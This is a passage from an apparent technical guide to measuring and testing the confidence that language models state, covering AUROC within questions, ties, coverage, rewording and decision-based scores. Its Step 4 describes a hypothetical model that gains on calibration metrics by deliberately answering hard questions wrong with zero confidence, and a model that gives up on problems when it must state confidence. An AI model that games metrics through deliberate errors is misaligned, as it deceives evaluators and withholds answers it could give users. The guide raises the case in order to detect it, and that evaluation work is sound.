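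A model that has only learned its average accuracy will fail this step. An informative model whose confidence is too high can also fail, so a developer should compute the skill again after rescaling the confidence on separate answers. If the skill is still close to zero, the confidence probably carries little usable information.

When a test covers several datasets, the overall base rate is too weak a baseline. The flat model improves on it by 38% just by distinguishing the datasets. The improvement disappears when the baseline uses a separate constant for each dataset.

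### Step 2: compute AUROC inside each dataset and question

Pooling datasets inflates AUROC for the same reason. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pairs of right and wrong answers by whether both come from the same group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of pairs from the same group. Bulut groups answers by problem, but the formula works for datasets too. In the flat model's results, 31% of pairs come from the same dataset, and all of these are ties, so they have an AUROC of 0.5. The other pairs have an AUROC of 0.95, because a right answer usually comes from the easy dataset and a wrong one from the hard dataset. The weighted average is 0.81.

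*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that in both datasets, a third model states 0.8 on 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and 0.4 on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.70 in each dataset and 0.70 pooled. The pooled figure would rank it below the flat model, even though the flat model can't distinguish between answers from the same dataset.

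Pooling answers to different questions has the same effect. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the easier question and one right on the harder one. If every answer to the easier question gets a confidence score of 1 and every answer to the harder one gets 0, the AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

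Bulut found a gap this large in real data. Bulut closely reconstructed a published method that uses a reasoning model's internal state after the first four tokens to predict whether the model will succeed. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, so the method had apparently learned which problems were hard.

A developer can measure discrimination within questions by sampling about ten answers to each question, computing AUROC for every question with both right and wrong answers, and averaging the results. This excludes questions that the model always or never solves, so the developer should report how many remain. Error bars should come from resampling whole questions, since answers to the same question aren't independent.

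Zhou and colleagues did this for token-level certainty, which is computed from the model's output probabilities rather than a stated number. For all five models and all four certainty measures, certainty was better at identifying questions the model was likely to get right than at picking out right answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at picking out right answers to the same question. Such a signal can still help a system send hard questions to a stronger model.

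If each question has only one answer, λ is zero and AUROC doesn't measure discrimination within questions. The developer can still compare the model's confidence with a predictor that uses only the question. Bulut's predictor used a human difficulty rating, the topic, simple text statistics and the identity of the model, all available before the model had written anything. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on a small test of 17 problems.

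The success rate on a question's other samples doesn't work as a baseline for comparing answers to the same question, because it ranks every wrong answer above every right one. For example, if six of ten answers are right, each right answer has five right ones among the other nine, while each wrong answer has six.

### Step 3: count the values in use

If a model states value i on a share sᵢ of its answers, the effective number of values is

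$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of distinct values when all of them are equally common, and is close to 1 when one value dominates. Developers should report it along with the share of the most common value and the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both have the same confidence.

The plain count of distinct values can be very misleading. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models used 15 to 28 different values, but each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 used 21 values, but the reported shares imply an effective number of at most about 3.7. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used 17 values, they imply at most about 2.

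Those two models still had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.79, so a low count doesn't prove that confidence is uninformative. A low count is more useful for explaining a low AUROC. Gemma 3 1B, for example, stated exactly 100 on 96% of Cacioli's multiple-choice questions, which gives an effective number of about 1.1, and its AUROC was 0.498. A high count doesn't prove that confidence is informative, since random numbers would also have a high count.

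Ties also limit the thresholds a user can choose. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive. The model stated only eight distinct confidence values. A user who wanted 98% accuracy would fall just short by discarding 23.6% of the answers, which left the rest 97.9% accurate, and the next available threshold discarded 39.7%. When confidence was read from the probabilities the model gave to the digits, discarding 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

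Some area measures hide this by drawing straight lines between thresholds. Merdjanovska and colleagues show how this affects the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the answers kept against the share discarded. By convention, accuracy is 100% when every answer is discarded. A model that always reports the same confidence and has 60% accuracy should score 0.60, because users can only keep everything or discard everything. A straight line from 60% to 100% gives it 0.80. In their experiments, agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five methods with straight lines and last with steps, which hold accuracy flat between thresholds. Steps are the right choice because no threshold gives users the results plotted along the straight line.

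A developer can make the same count on the training targets before training starts. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the targets ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how many of ten sampled answers were right. But the planned protocol kept only questions whose most common answer was right, which would remove most of the low targets.

### Step 4: compare accuracy with a correctness-only model

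A model can improve nearly every confidence measure by making deliberate errors. Suppose the sorting model deliberately gave wrong answers, with confidence zero, to the 400 hard questions where it now states 0.2. Its ECE would stay at zero, its pooled AUROC would rise from 0.88 to 0.96, and its Brier improvement over the base rate would rise from 48% to 76%. The problem would show in its accuracy on the hard dataset, which would fall from 30% to 14%.

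The comparison model should start from the same weights and train on the same questions. The developer then compares the models' accuracy and abstention in several bands of difficulty, because a model that gives up on the hardest tenth of questions may barely change its average. The developer should rate difficulty using human ratings or separate samples from the original model. If the comparison model's own test answers were used, questions it had guessed correctly would count as easy, and any other model would seem to do worse on them.

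This step can't show why accuracy fell. The confidence reward might have interfered with learning to solve problems. A further check is to have the trained model answer without stating its confidence. If its accuracy recovers, the model probably stops attempting problems only when it has to state its confidence. If accuracy doesn't recover, the cause is still unclear, and someone should read a sample of the answers with confidence near zero.

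### Step 5: report coverage on questions the model can solve

A model can have a very low error rate on the answers it keeps because it withdraws almost all its answers. In one of Cacioli's tests, DeepSeek-R1 answered 452 two-choice questions, then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. It got 98.7% right but kept only 24 answers, all of them right. The filter was useless despite this perfect accuracy because it withdrew 95% of the right answers.

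The developer should therefore collect questions that the original model solved in, say, at least nine of ten samples, and report how many of them the trained model answers. If the trained model always answers, the developer should report the share of these questions on which its confidence is above the user's threshold. In the invented example, the original model could reliably solve 60 of the hard questions. The flat model's confidence is below a threshold of 0.5 on all 60, because it assigns 0.3 to every question in that dataset.

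A model that answers everything with high confidence passes this step perfectly, so evaluators need to report coverage alongside the error rate on the answers kept.

### Step 6: repeat on unfamiliar data

The new dataset in the example has 500 questions, and both models get half of them right. The flat model fails to identify the dataset and assigns 0.9 to every answer. The sorting model assigns 0.95 to half of its answers and gets 70% of those right, and it assigns 0.7 to the other half and gets 30% right. Both models are now badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.40 and 0.33, but only the sorting model's confidence is worth rescaling.

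Discrimination can also disappear on harder questions. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), AUROC was 0.78 on MedQA and 0.89 on the medical part of another test, but 0.51 on the much harder MedXpertQA. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% of the MedXpertQA questions right, nearly three times as many as Qwen2.5-32B, but its AUROC was 0.41, so its right answers tended to have lower confidence than its wrong ones.

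Results also depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew nearly all its right answers in the keep-or-withdraw test, had an AUROC of 0.77 when it stated confidence as a number on general-knowledge questions. Three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw test but had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57 with stated numbers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found no correlation between models' AUROCs on the two tests across the 20 models that took both. Developers should test confidence in the form that users will see.

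### What ECE and AUROC leave out

ECE depends on how the confidence values are binned. Suppose a model states 0.85 on half its answers and gets 95% of them right, and states 0.95 on the other half and gets 85% right. With ten equal bins, ECE is 0.10. With five, both values fall into the same bin and ECE is zero, even though the model is less accurate when it states higher confidence. When a model uses only a few values, each value should have its own bin.

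Grouping answers by stated confidence doesn't work when there are many values and few answers, because the groups are too small. With groups of ten answers, a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 0.5 would have an average gap of about 0.12 between confidence and accuracy from chance alone. Dai and Wang handle this by reporting ECE with several kinds of binning. The Brier score avoids the problem because it needs no bins.

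AUROC needs no bins either, but it depends only on the ranking of the confidence values. In the 100-question example, the model that output 1.0 and 0.8 therefore had the same AUROC as the one that output 0.9 and 0.3.

### Confidence under rewording

Neither measure shows whether confidence changes when someone words the request differently. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three tests that don't require correctness labels. Robustness is one minus the average standard deviation of confidence across ten wordings of the instructions, counting only answers with the same meaning. Stability is the same calculation for repeated samples with the same meaning under one wording. Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

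One study tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability, but only 0.03 for sensitivity. A model that ignores its answer and always states 0.95 would have perfect robustness and stability, so those two scores mean little by themselves. It is better to compare how much confidence varies across wordings with how much it varies across questions. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.01 across wordings and 0.02 across questions, wording accounts for a fifth of the variance.

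The paper also includes a simulation whose estimator names are easy to misread. The estimator called "constant" states each question's true success rate, so it is constant only across answers to the same question. Its AUROC is 0.83 because success rates in the simulation are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives an expected AUROC of exactly 5/6. The estimator that states 0.5 for everything is called "prior", and its AUROC is 0.50, as it would be for any model that always stated the same number. The simulation is another example of the pooling error, since the 0.83 comes entirely from question difficulty.

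That estimator scores zero on sensitivity, which exposes it. But a low score doesn't always indicate a bad estimator, because two different answers can both be wrong and deserve the same low confidence. Uninformative confidence can also score high. An estimator that randomly stated 0 or 1 scored 0.18 in the simulation, well above the 0.03 for real stated confidence on SciQ. When correctness labels are available, AUROC within questions is a better test.

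Rewording the request for confidence can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models for confidence as a percentage, then as one of ten verbal categories. Five of the models got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right when using the categories. Any rewording test should therefore also report accuracy.

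### Measures based on decisions

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, score confidence by the decisions it leads to. Like RLCR's reward, the score, called BAS, is an average over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But it keeps the full penalty of t/(1−t) for accepting a wrong answer at threshold t. At a stated confidence of c, the score is c for a right answer and

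$$c + \ln(1-c)$$

for a wrong one. The penalty has no upper limit, so an error costs 1.40 at a confidence of 0.9 and 5.91 at 0.999.

The measure is also proper, and it heavily penalizes confident errors that barely affect ECE and AURC. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68% and 69%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 had more errors with confidence close to 1. However, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that a single error with near-certain confidence can dominate the average. At a stated confidence of exactly 1, the penalty is infinite, so testers must choose a cap, and the result may depend heavily on it.

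BAS, like the Brier score, should be compared with a constant baseline. After Wu and colleagues rescaled the confidence of five models on SimpleQA, Llama 3.3's BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. But a model with the same 19.4% accuracy could also score 0.02 by reporting the same confidence on every question. The other four models' rescaled scores were also within about 0.01 of their constant baselines. Rescaling made the confidence much safer to act on, but these scores don't show that it was more useful than a constant.

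A developer who knows the user's threshold can test confidence directly at that threshold. Cacioli's validity screen, borrowed from checks on personality questionnaires, counts right and wrong answers with confidence above and below a chosen cutoff. It labels confidence Invalid if at least 95% of wrong answers are above the cutoff, if at least half of right answers are below it, or if right answers fall below it more often than wrong ones, provided the result is statistically clear. To be Valid, confidence must also separate right from wrong answers better than chance.

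The trivia study used an earlier version of the screen with a cut point of 50, which labelled all seven small models Invalid. On average, 92% of their responses had a confidence of 95 or more. With the corrected screen, 24 of 33 models were Invalid on general-knowledge questions at a cut point of 50, but 28 or 29 were Valid at cut points from 90 to 95. The trivia result therefore means that a threshold of 50 would have been useless. It doesn't prove that the confidence carried no information, and AUROC was in fact 0.53 to 0.68.

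A Valid label is also weak evidence, since Gemma 3 12B received one at a cut point of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505. The screen needs at least 35 errors to confirm that a model's confidence stays high on nearly all of them, which means about 700 questions for a model that is right 95% of the time.

Another decision-based check is to vary the penalty that the prompt sets for a wrong answer. Stated confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, confidence did stay steady, but the models didn't abstain more often as the penalty rose, so the problem was how they used their confidence.

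### Testing hedges in words

The same steps work for verbal hedging once each response has a numerical rating of how confident it sounds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three language models act as readers and rate each response three times. A model's ratings might depend partly on whether it believes the answer. To guard against this, a developer can have it rate the same hedges attached to statements that nobody can check, as Yeh and colleagues did when they built their list of hedging phrases.

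The trained model should then be compared with the original model answering normally and with the original model instructed to express uncertainty, a baseline Yeh and colleagues call Hedged QA. Training is worthwhile only if it beats the instruction. Yeh and colleagues' own method, which rescales a confidence estimate and rewrites the response with phrases to match, beat Hedged QA on calibration and on preserving the original response's meaning.

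That comparison didn't include AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the rewritten hedges separate right answers from wrong ones. The additional measure, Faithfulness Divergence, doesn't show this either. It penalises a misleading hedge less when readers disagree about what the hedge means, so vague wording could improve the score.

Counting how often the model hedges on wrong answers and on right ones would help. A model that hedges on 90% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones may sound suitably cautious and have a lower ECE than before training, but the presence of a hedge predicts errors with an AUROC of only 0.525, lower even than that of the untrained models in *Wrong with Confidence*.
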